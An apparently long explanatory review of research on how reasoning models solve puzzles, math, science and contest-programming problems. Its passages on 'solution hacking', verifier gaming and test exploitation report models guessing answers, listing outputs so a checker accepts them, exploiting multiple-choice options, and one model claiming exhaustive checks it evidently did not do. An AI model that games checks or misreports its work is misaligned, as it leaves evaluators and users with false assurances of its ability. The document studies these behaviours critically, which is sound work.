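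The models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of the tasks but passed all five of the other tests for only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one, but that doesn't explain as easily why the ranking also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar grid accuracy, but Gemini's rate of passing all five tests was 20.6 percentage points higher. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest grid accuracy of the five models, nine points below MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

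### Hidden rules in games

On ConceptARC, the reasoning models far outscored the standard ones, but a study of games found the opposite. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models short records of play and asked them to state the rules. The games were variants of chess, poker, dice and blackjack, each with both ordinary and invented rules.

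In the chess variant, each of eight pieces followed its own rule and moved at least three times. Four rules resembled normal chess moves, and the other four were special, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the true one, and its judgments matched the human majority in all 100 cases that people checked.

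Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules, but the standard models were better at finding the special ones. The main comparison was uneven, because some of the reasoning models were small. The version of R1, for example, had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The researchers therefore added closer pairs for chess. These are averages over the six rules of each kind:

| Model | Ordinary rules | Special rules |
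|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 99% | 41% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 (standard) | 93% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (reasoning) | 97% | 17% |

To explain the result, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error after $N$ steps is

$$E_N = \rho^2 E_{N-1} + \gamma^2\sigma^2, \qquad \rho = 1 - \gamma\alpha$$

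Here $\alpha$ measures how well each step addresses the remaining error, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model adjusts its belief, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each step. The researchers argue that the error must fall and then rise as reasoning gets longer, so every problem has a best reasoning length.

Their own formula does not support this, because with constant settings the error always moves in one direction. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the error starts at 4, it falls to 1.69, 0.86 and 0.56, then levels off near 0.39. The error can grow from the start if the steps point the wrong way (a negative $\alpha$), so the formula can describe harmful reasoning, but it does not predict a best length.

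The traces are more useful evidence. In failed traces from three reasoning models, the most common error was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or the positions of chess pieces. It accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and the model. This resembles the ConceptARC rules that sort colours by their numbers. But some of the special rules involve prime numbers or sums, so looking for arithmetic was sometimes reasonable.

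Telling GPT-4o to think step by step hardly changed its chess scores, so writing out steps is not enough to cause the problem. The reasoning models improved when the prompt gave them a fixed sequence of steps, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The worked examples may also have hinted at what kind of rule to look for.

The scoring may account for some of the gap. The judge compared each stated rule with the true one but did not check whether the stated rule fitted the recorded moves. Several rules can fit the same three moves, so a rule that fitted them but was not the true one counted as wrong, though ConceptARC's graders would have called it correct-unintended. If reasoning models search longer and find more such rules, they would lose points in the games but could still gain some on ConceptARC, where a shortcut often gives the right grid.

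Another difference is that the games required the model only to state the rule, while ConceptARC requires the model to apply it. A written trace helps with long, exact work. In ordinary chess, whose rules the models know, reasoning models have a large advantage. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that they won 45.4% of games against an opponent that moved at random, while standard models won 0.7% and made three times as many errors in following instructions.

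Reasoning training may therefore help models apply rules more than it helps them find the intended ones. ConceptARC could test this, but Beger and colleagues classified only the rules given by people and reasoning models. For GPT-4o and the other standard models, they scored only the grids.

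## Six consecutive primes: correct answers found by search or guessing

A model could solve the grid puzzles through a rule nobody intended, and in mathematics and science it can similarly find a correct answer by trying candidates instead of deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it.

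The model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162.3. Consecutive primes of that size lie close together, so all six had to be near the root. The model tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 and multiplied primes until the product of one set matched the number. That range contains seven primes, so only two runs of six were possible. The correct run is 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177 and 200,183.

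A grader who checks only the answer would give the solution full marks. Ren and colleagues call it "solution hacking" because it used a search instead of the number-theoretic derivation they think the problem was meant to test.

### What counts as solution hacking

They call a solution a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, the model replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a strategy experts would not accept for that problem. A method can differ from the official solution without being a hack.

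Ren and colleagues apply the definition by asking three questions. Does the strategy replace a step the problem is meant to test, or only an incidental one? Does it avoid the ability being tested, or use it in another way? Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Testing a candidate answer can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fitted and stopped, without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, another solution first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues accept the second solution.

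They sort hacks into five types and a remainder. These are the shares among the solutions flagged by their automatic detector:

| Type | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated trial | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
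| Formula guessing | Asserts a remembered or plausible formula | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

In a typical example of guessing a formula, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the tension analysis, wrote "let's recall known fact", and answered that the shape was a parabola, with a two-line justification. The answer was right, but the model had skipped the derivation.

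### Whether the primes solution meets the definition

The rope solution fits the definition well, but the primes solution probably does not. Ren and colleagues say that the search only verifies that the candidate matches the given product. That check is enough to prove the answer correct here, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. The model would need to rule out other candidates for the thallium salts, but it does not need to for the primes.

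The search can also be justified mathematically. The sixth root of the product must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes, so only runs with primes on both sides of the root need checking. Moving to the next run replaces the smallest prime with a larger one, which increases the product, so only one run can have the given product.

Programmers accept this method too. In a thread on the contest site Codeforces, Tobby_And_Friends asked how to tell whether a number is a product of consecutive primes. One reply explained that if there are two primes, they must be the nearest primes on either side of the number's square root, and pointed to an extension for any number of primes. Another suggested finding the smallest prime factor first, which for this problem would mean trying nearly 18,000 smaller primes.

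The method also generalises to larger instances. Near a number $x$, the average gap between primes is about $\ln x$, which is 12 near 200,000 and about 230 for 100-digit numbers. Even with 100-digit primes, a computer would have to test only a few thousand numbers around the root.

Ren and colleagues could still be right if the problem's author had a particular derivation in mind, but they do not describe one, and their definition accepts any method that experts would. A stronger objection would be that the model had not done the checks it reported. In another solution, a model claimed to have shown by exhaustive testing that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1,867. If the model in the primes example also invented its tests, its solution would be unsupported for that reason, not because it used search.

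This doubt applies to only a minority of the flagged solutions. Numerical search and enumeration together make up 16% of those in mathematics and less in the other two subjects.

### How often models take shortcuts

The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The rate rose with difficulty in each of the three subjects.

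The definition requires a correct answer, but these percentages include wrong ones because the detector had no information about which answers were correct. The difference is large for GPT-4.1, a standard model. The detector flagged 60.4% of its solutions, but only 7% of those had the right answer. The rise with difficulty therefore partly reflects what models do when they are stuck, whether or not they reach the right answer.

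The rate depends on more than difficulty. It was 16% on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because whole numbers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

To see how shortcuts affect a model's score, they remove the flagged answers from its accuracy:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - s)$$

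Here $s$ is the share of correct answers that the detector flagged. These are the results on the contest and expert-level problems combined:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
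| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 on accuracy, but the adjustment reverses their order. GPT-5.5's adjusted score is 48.1 × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0, and Kimi-K3's is 46.9 × (1 − 0.110) = 41.7. With about 320 solutions per model, however, each score has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so either lead could be due to chance.

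Gemini's 8.2% is also not directly comparable with Kimi-K3's 11.0%. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, judge the solutions, and a solution counts as a hack if two of them flag it. No model judges its own solutions, so a Gemini solution counts as a hack only if both of the other judges flag it. This stricter requirement lowers the measured hack rates of all three judge models.

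The table mainly compares reasoning models with each other. Ren and colleagues included GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference, and it differs from the others in age and accuracy as well as in reasoning. Its 44.1% is based on only about 15 flagged answers, so it is weak evidence on whether reasoning makes shortcuts more or less common.

### How far to trust the labels

To test the detector, experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions without knowing its verdicts. They found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions. The detector's verdicts matched the experts' labels in 75.4% of cases. It found 61% of the hacks they identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean.

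Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the detector misses more hacks than it falsely reports, but this does not follow when the true rate is low. If 10% of the solutions in some group were hacks, a detector with the same error rates would flag 0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90%, or 21.4%. It would overstate any true rate below about 30% and understate any above it.

The error rates evidently vary, though, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions. The 17% may be unusually high because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the expert sample. When they corrected for this, using an earlier version of the detector, their estimates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 13% to about 22% in physics. This supports the lower bound for the three models whose solutions the experts read, but it is weaker support for the individual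 rates of the other eight.

Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, considers this validation stronger than the one in that paper, where a single annotator labelled everything. But using several experts doesn't measure disagreement either, unless at least two of them label the same solutions.

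Other evidence suggests that complete reasoning is hard to distinguish from incomplete reasoning when the answer is correct. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026), two people sorted 300 answers from five small standard models into six categories and agreed on 279. All 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer had complete reasoning or "hollow" reasoning that skipped steps.

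Identifying the type of shortcut is even harder. When an expert and the earlier detector both flagged a hack, they assigned it the same type only 48% of the time, so the share of each type is a rough estimate.

### Telling models to avoid shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tried to prevent hacks by changing the prompt. They wrote four sets of instructions that forbade shortcuts in different ways and let the model decline to answer. They tested them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, with 1,008 solutions per prompt. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the mildest and strictest alternatives:

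| Prompt | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Adjusted score | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| States how solutions will be graded, allows exhaustive search where appropriate | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Requires a method in advance and labels for guessed steps | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

They argue that banning shortcuts would have raised the adjusted score if the models had been able to derive the answers they had guessed. Instead, the models mostly declined to answer. On contest mathematics, where the problems were easier, one of the prompts did raise the adjusted score, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some of the shortcuts there may have been habit rather than necessity.

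The strictest prompt also prevented some sound solutions. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those points came from answers the detector had not flagged. Claude's adjusted score fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed. The mildest prompt looks better because it nearly halved the number of flagged solutions without reducing the adjusted score. It would also have allowed the search for six primes if the model explained why the search was complete.

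A model told to derive its answer might still guess and write a more convincing justification, which could reduce the number of flags without reducing the number of shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found that their earlier detector's verdicts tended to depend on whether a text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the important steps.

### Shortcuts in reasoning and standard models

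Ren and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages shortcuts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* and compared reasoning models directly with standard ones.

Each of their tasks describes several trains and states which ones go east. The model has to find a short logical rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. A program that checks only the direction of each train accepts the list. The researchers caught these cases by renaming the trains and checking the same output again, since a list of the old names then fails while a rule about red cars still works.

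Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. Three standard models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the chat version of GPT-5, never passed by listing. GPT-5 did so four times, and the small GPT-5 nano did so 368 times. GPT-5 mini did so more than 80 times at high reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and never at low effort. Nearly all of these passes were on the harder half of the tasks.

The two kinds of model do differ here, but unevenly. GPT-5 nano produced about three-quarters of the cases, and two of the three Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning produced none. GPT-5 found a genuine rule for 50% of the hardest tasks, compared with 14% for its chat version, so its four lists barely reduce its advantage.

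Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence about the cause by training two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on these tasks. They rewarded one copy whenever its output gave the right directions, and the other only if the output still worked after renaming. About halfway through the 500 training steps, the first copy began to earn more and more reward from outputs that failed after renaming. The second copy showed no gap between how often its outputs gave the right directions and how often they still worked after renaming. A reward that accepts lists can therefore teach a model to write them, at least for this kind of task and a model of this size.

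In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a matched pair, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, along with other models, on difficult brainteasers. They found that models sometimes used brute force when a more insightful solution existed. With a prompt that discouraged brute force and guessing, R1's accuracy on the 242 mathematics puzzles rose from 66.8% to 70.2%, while V3's fell from 58.0% to 55.6%. These changes amount to about eight and six puzzles, too few to show that the two models respond differently.

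### When an unintended method is a defect

The list of trains and the search for primes both replace the expected reasoning, but only the list fails on every new instance. The list is therefore a much greater concern for someone who wants to know whether a model can handle other problems of the same kind. A teacher testing a particular proof technique might object to both, but could prevent this by asking for the proof.

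Sometimes the examiner wants a quicker method. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "shortcut" in its everyday sense, for a quick method that takes advantage of the numbers, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,332. With four-digit numbers, the five models they tested used such methods in only 20% to 39% of their answers to suitable problems. This rose to 68% to 86% when the prompt encouraged intuition and easy calculations.

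The same prompt gave models extra freedom, which helped only those that could carry out the quick method. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points, but the smallest models got worse. One of them, Qwen3-8B, lost 8 to 10 points on problems where the quick method helped little or not at all.

Models did much worse at judging when a quick method applies. When asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make a problem significantly faster to solve, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every problem, suitable or not. The other four models correctly rejected at most 21% of the unsuitable problems. But some of the labels are debatable. Zhuang and colleagues pair 98 × 34 with 47 × 40, which they present as having no shortcut, but many people would work out 47 × 4 in their heads and add a zero. The study limited answers to 512 tokens and did not compare standard models with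 reasoning models.

Multiple-choice tests also let a model avoid the intended reasoning by working backwards from the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 reasoning and standard models questions with and without options. A model that solves 60% of questions without options should score about 70% with four options, by guessing on the rest. The paper counts any higher score as exploitation. It found that large models gained substantially more than guessing would explain if they could reason after seeing the options.

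Some of that gain may come from sound methods. If a question asks which of four numbers solves an equation, substituting each one proves which is correct, and Ren and colleagues explicitly exclude eliminating given options from their definition. The score is still higher than the model would get without options, and people usually ask questions without them.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models on three tests, with and without reasoning, and sometimes showed them only the answer options. Reasoning improved accuracy in most of the 36 model-test combinations when models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Even without the question, GPT-5 chose the right option 55.7% of the time on a grade-school science test, far more often than chance.

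In the traces, models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements and tried to reconstruct the missing question, which suggests that they were not always guessing superficially. On the science test, the reconstructed questions matched the real ones in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, though they treat the traces as only partial evidence.

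In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the hidden question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine, which was correct, but it did so because the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

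## Contest programming: choosing an algorithm and writing it correctly

In a programming contest, the contestant writes a program, and the organisers run it on hidden tests that go well beyond the few samples in the problem statement. A program that only stores the answers to the samples fails, so the score measures generalisation to new instances more directly than checking a single grid or number does.

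Each problem also limits the running time. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the input is two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, each up to a million digits long. The program has three seconds to find the smallest number of digits to change in T so that it appears inside S. The obvious method compares T with S at every possible position. If S has a million digits and T half a million, that takes about 250 billion comparisons, far too many for three seconds. The fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, can count the mismatches at all positions together in some tens of millions of steps.

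### Making 6 from coins of 1, 3 and 4

Suppose the task is to make a given amount from as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A greedy method makes the choice that looks best at each step, which here means taking the largest coin that fits. To make 6, it uses three coins (4, 1 and 1), although two coins worth 3 would be enough.

Dynamic programming solves the smaller amounts first and stores the results. Whatever the last coin is, the coins before it must make the remaining amount in the fewest possible coins. If $f(n)$ is the fewest coins for the amount $n$, and $f(0) = 0$, then

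$$f(n) = 1 + \min\{f(n-1),\, f(n-3),\, f(n-4)\}$$

leaving out any negative amounts. For 6, the program looks up $f(5) = 2$, $f(3) = 1$ and $f(2) = 2$, takes the smallest and adds one coin, which gives 2.

| Amount | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Dynamic programming | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

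If the sample tests use the amounts 5, 7 and 8, the greedy program passes them all, but it fails at 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. A third program could try every sequence of coins. It would always be correct, but for an amount of 100 there are about 4 × 10²⁰ sequences, while the dynamic program fills in 100 table entries. A contestant has to find a method that is both correct and fast, then code it without a mistake.

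### What the medallists labelled

Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from leading contests up to April 2025, saving each one before solutions appeared online. Medallists from international programming olympiads labelled the algorithms each problem needs and sorted the problems into three groups. Knowledge-heavy problems, like the one about the two strings, are easy for someone who knows the right technique. Logic-heavy problems need a long, careful derivation. Observation-heavy problems depend on a single insight, after which the program is short.

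One observation-heavy problem is a game in which two players take turns repainting a row of red and blue cells. The solver computes the winner for short rows by brute force and notices that the results eventually repeat every 34 lengths. In a mathematics solution, Ren and colleagues would probably call this pattern guessing, but a contest requires only a working program.

The study tested 20 models without tools and gave each model one attempt per problem. The best model, o4-mini at high effort, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its Elo rating was 2,116, which is in the top 1.5% of human contestants. On this scale, a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own.

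No model solved a hard problem, meaning one rated above 3,000. This is limited evidence of a special barrier, because a person rated 2,116 would probably have solved none either. Under the usual Elo formula, a contestant with that rating solves a problem rated 3,000 about 0.6% of the time, and the published percentages are consistent with 71 problems per level.

### Where reasoning helped

The study included two matched pairs of models: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on. It also included a later version of V3.

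| Model | Easy | Medium | Rating | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 12.7% | 0% | 557 | 1,020 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 (standard) | 32.4% | 5.6% | 984 | 2,712 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 56.3% | 9.9% | 1,442 | 16,716 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 16.9% | 1.4% | 804 | 3,554 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 36.6% | 1.4% | 992 | 19,075 |

Reasoning raised the rating in both pairs. However, the newer V3, still a standard model, closed almost half of the gap between the original V3 and R1. R1 also used 16 times as many tokens as the original V3, and the study did not compare them at equal token counts.

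The gains varied widely by type of problem. The largest were in combinatorics (counting arrangements), where R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points above V3's. R1 gained about 700 points on segment trees, which are used to answer questions about parts of a list quickly, and Claude gained about 500 on data structures. On game theory, R1's gain was among its smallest, and Claude did worse with thinking on. Claude's drop may be due to chance, since the collection contains only 27 game-theory problems, but gains were also small on greedy problems and others that depend on an insight.

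Writing out intermediate results may help less on problems that require a key observation than on those that require a long derivation. By contrast, giving o4-mini at medium effort ten attempts instead of one raised its rating from 1,793 to 2,334, and game theory and greedy problems were among the five types that improved most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a contestant can often solve such problems by guessing a rule, so extra attempts help.

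### Wrong ideas in clean code

The medallists also read, line by line, 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. o3-mini's submissions had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the human ones, and 25 fewer in its implementation. Every mistake in initialising variables or formatting input and output came from a person.

This is almost the reverse of the Tower of Hanoi, where models mostly seemed to know the method but make mistakes carrying it out. In a contest, the computer carries out the steps, so the model mainly has to choose the method.

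The comparison with people is not quite fair, because o3-mini could not run its programs. It had 45 more submissions than the people did that gave wrong answers even on the sample tests. People usually run these tests first and discard an idea that fails them, so many of their errors of this kind never reach the judges. That could account for much of the difference of 34. The medallists did not analyse a standard model's errors in the same detail, so we cannot tell from the study whether reasoning changes the mix of errors.

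### Carrying out a named algorithm

A contest score depends on both the choice of algorithm and the code. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test one algorithm at a time. Experienced contest programmers wrote more than 3,000 new problems covering 27 algorithms. Each prompt names the algorithm and forbids running code, and the model replies with numbers. AlgBench therefore doesn't test whether a model can choose between greedy and dynamic programming. For the coin problem, an AlgBench prompt would say "use dynamic programming" and the model would have to fill in the table itself.

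DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model, scored 92% on the simplest group of methods, such as recursion and exhaustive search. It scored 49% on both the group that includes dynamic programming and heuristic searches such as A*. Most other leading models' scores fell by a similar amount.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to reinforcement learning on individual problems, which they say never teaches the ideas behind an algorithm. Their appendix gives a reason to doubt this, because several of the 25 models they list as reasoning models are standard models, and the scores of these models fall about as steeply. Google's Gemma 3 27B dropped from 50% on the simplest methods to 23% on heuristic search, and Llama 3.3 70B from 45% to 21%. None of the standard models forms a matched pair with a reasoning model, so we can't tell much from these scores about what reasoning adds.

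As in the Tower of Hanoi, accumulated execution errors could explain part of the fall, since filling in a dynamic-programming table by hand can take hundreds of steps. Sun and colleagues wrote each problem at three levels of computational difficulty. Separate scores for each level would help test this explanation, but their main results combine the levels.

Some of the problems may also be faulty. On dynamic programming over trees, the small Qwen3-8B scored 30%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 18%. One sample problem asks how many ways eight students of different heights can stand in rows of six, one and one, with the six in front. Heights must fall from left to right and from back to front. If the rows line up on the left, these rules allow only one arrangement, so the problem doesn't need dynamic programming. Putting the row of six at the back would allow 21 arrangements,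 which may be what the writer intended.

### Dropping a design midway

Sun and colleagues also report that models often set up a correct dynamic program, then write something like "Wait, maybe there is a better solution" and switch to another method. Their explanation involves entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Entropy is close to zero when the model is almost sure what comes next, as it often is with the brackets and numbers in a table. Sun and colleagues found many such tokens near words like "wait" in traces from Qwen3 models. They argue that reinforcement learning favours less predictable tokens and so makes models less likely to do the routine work of filling in a table.

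This shows only that the two occur together. A trace that fills in a table is full of brackets and numbers, so almost any word in it will have some nearby. A better test would be to prevent the switch and measure whether accuracy rises. A model may also switch for a good reason. In the example printed as a correct design, the recurrence mixes up its indices, so the model was arguably right to reconsider it. Language models also labelled the errors, with o3 assigning the categories.

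### Planning first, and running the code

Prompting a standard model to plan differs from training it to reason. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems, with 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three levels of difficulty. They prompted the models either for code alone or for a detailed plan and a proof followed by code.

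| Model | Code only | Plan and proof first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.2% | 63.5% |

With the plan, GPT-4o did worst on greedy problems, solving 28.9%. Jha and Jha found that it often invented a false justification for a greedy rule and then coded that rule. In the coin problem, this would mean claiming to prove that the largest coin is always best. On hard dynamic-programming problems, GPT-4o solved none and Claude solved three of 15 (20%).

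Wrong answers, rather than crashes or slow programs, accounted for 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115. Claude's compile errors rose from 9 to 31 when it had to write a plan, at least partly because some answers reached the 2,048-token limit before they were complete. If all 22 extra errors had been correct programs, Claude would have scored 70.5%, so the limit may hide a benefit from planning.

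The pass rates are probably too high overall, because the problems are old enough to be in the training data and each program had to pass at most three public tests. If three tests used amounts picked at random from a wide range, the greedy coin program would pass all three 42% of the time.

Letting the model run code fixes a different weakness. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (2026) compares three ways of solving 40 kinds of algorithmic task: the model reasons in ordinary language, writes code and simulates running it, or writes code that a computer runs. Running the code beat reasoning in language by 31.6 percentage points, while simulating it beat reasoning in language by only 0.15 points.

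The benefit therefore came from reliable execution, not from expressing the method as code. This is also relevant to the dispute over allowing code in the Hanoi test, because it suggests that a model can write a workable procedure and still fail to carry it out itself. But a computer runs a wrong algorithm just as reliably, so the greedy program will return three coins for 6 every time.

### From contest medals to new algorithms

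The contest results from early 2025 quickly went out of date. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compares models' scores with the medal thresholds of past contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores would have earned five bronze medals and one silver at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Solutions to past problems may be in the training data, a flaw that live contests avoid. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from that year's ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, and a version of Gemini solved 10.

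Contest problems still have solutions that the organisers already know. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two textbook problems that had gone decades without such improvements. An internal Anthropic model had found the central algorithm.

The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers, then takes each in turn and searches for two others that cancel it, moving inwards from both ends of the list. Each search takes about $n$ steps, so the total is about $n^2$. The second problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every two of $n$ points in a network. The usual solution is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a dynamic program that allows routes through one more intermediate point at a time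 and checks each time whether each of the $n^2$ distances gets shorter. It repeats this for all $n$ points, so the total is about $n^3$ steps.

Many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and had used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The central algorithm calculates selected entries of the product of a tall, narrow table of numbers, $N \times D$, and a short, wide one, $D \times N$. The product has $N^2$ entries, of which only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ are needed. Calculating those one by one takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ operations, and known fast methods for calculating the whole product take at least $N^2$. The model started from a method published by Don Coppersmith in 1982, which splits the product into ever smaller ones until only single multiplications remain. It then skipped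 every multiplication that contributes only to unwanted entries. When $D$ is small enough compared with $N$, this leaves about $N^2/D^{1/18}$ multiplications, fewer than the number of entries in the product. Known methods for converting one problem into another extend the saving to 3SUM and shortest paths.

An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it produced this algorithm instead. The session ran without human input and used 16 million output tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as R1 used on a contest problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and an Anthropic model verified the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Later that month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm, also found by a Claude model, that refuted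 another long-standing assumption, that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

These results rule out the general claim that language models can only reassemble known algorithms. The model built on published work, as human researchers do, but no one had published an algorithm with these running times for it to copy. Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility that written reasoning is inherently limited on problems that need an insight, and these results count against that too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities and failed. The missing insight was that the identity behind Coppersmith's method has the right structure.

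These discoveries do not show how reliable such models are on ordinary problems. The account of the 3SUM result describes one successful session and gives no failure rate. One success is enough for a discovery that a proof checker can confirm, but someone who asks for a short program usually needs the first answer to be right and may have only a few sample tests to check it with. The new algorithms would not help in a contest. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as enormous. A contestant should still use the textbook method, and testing whether a model would choose it and code it correctly on the first attempt requires new problems with hidden tests.

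## One model before and after it is trained to reason

The closest comparison available tests a single model on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions start from the same network and training text, so any difference in how they solve the problems comes from the added training.

Researchers disagree about how training a model to reason changes it. One hypothesis is that training selects sound procedures that the base model already produces occasionally, making them more frequent. The other is that training creates procedures the base model did not have. If training only selects, a reasoning model can solve only problems that its base model could also solve with enough attempts.

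Selection is plausible because a model usually learns only from questions it already answers correctly some of the time, as in the training of R1-Zero.

### Ten problems and a hundred attempts

Researchers usually test the two hypotheses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and training raises that chance to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two.

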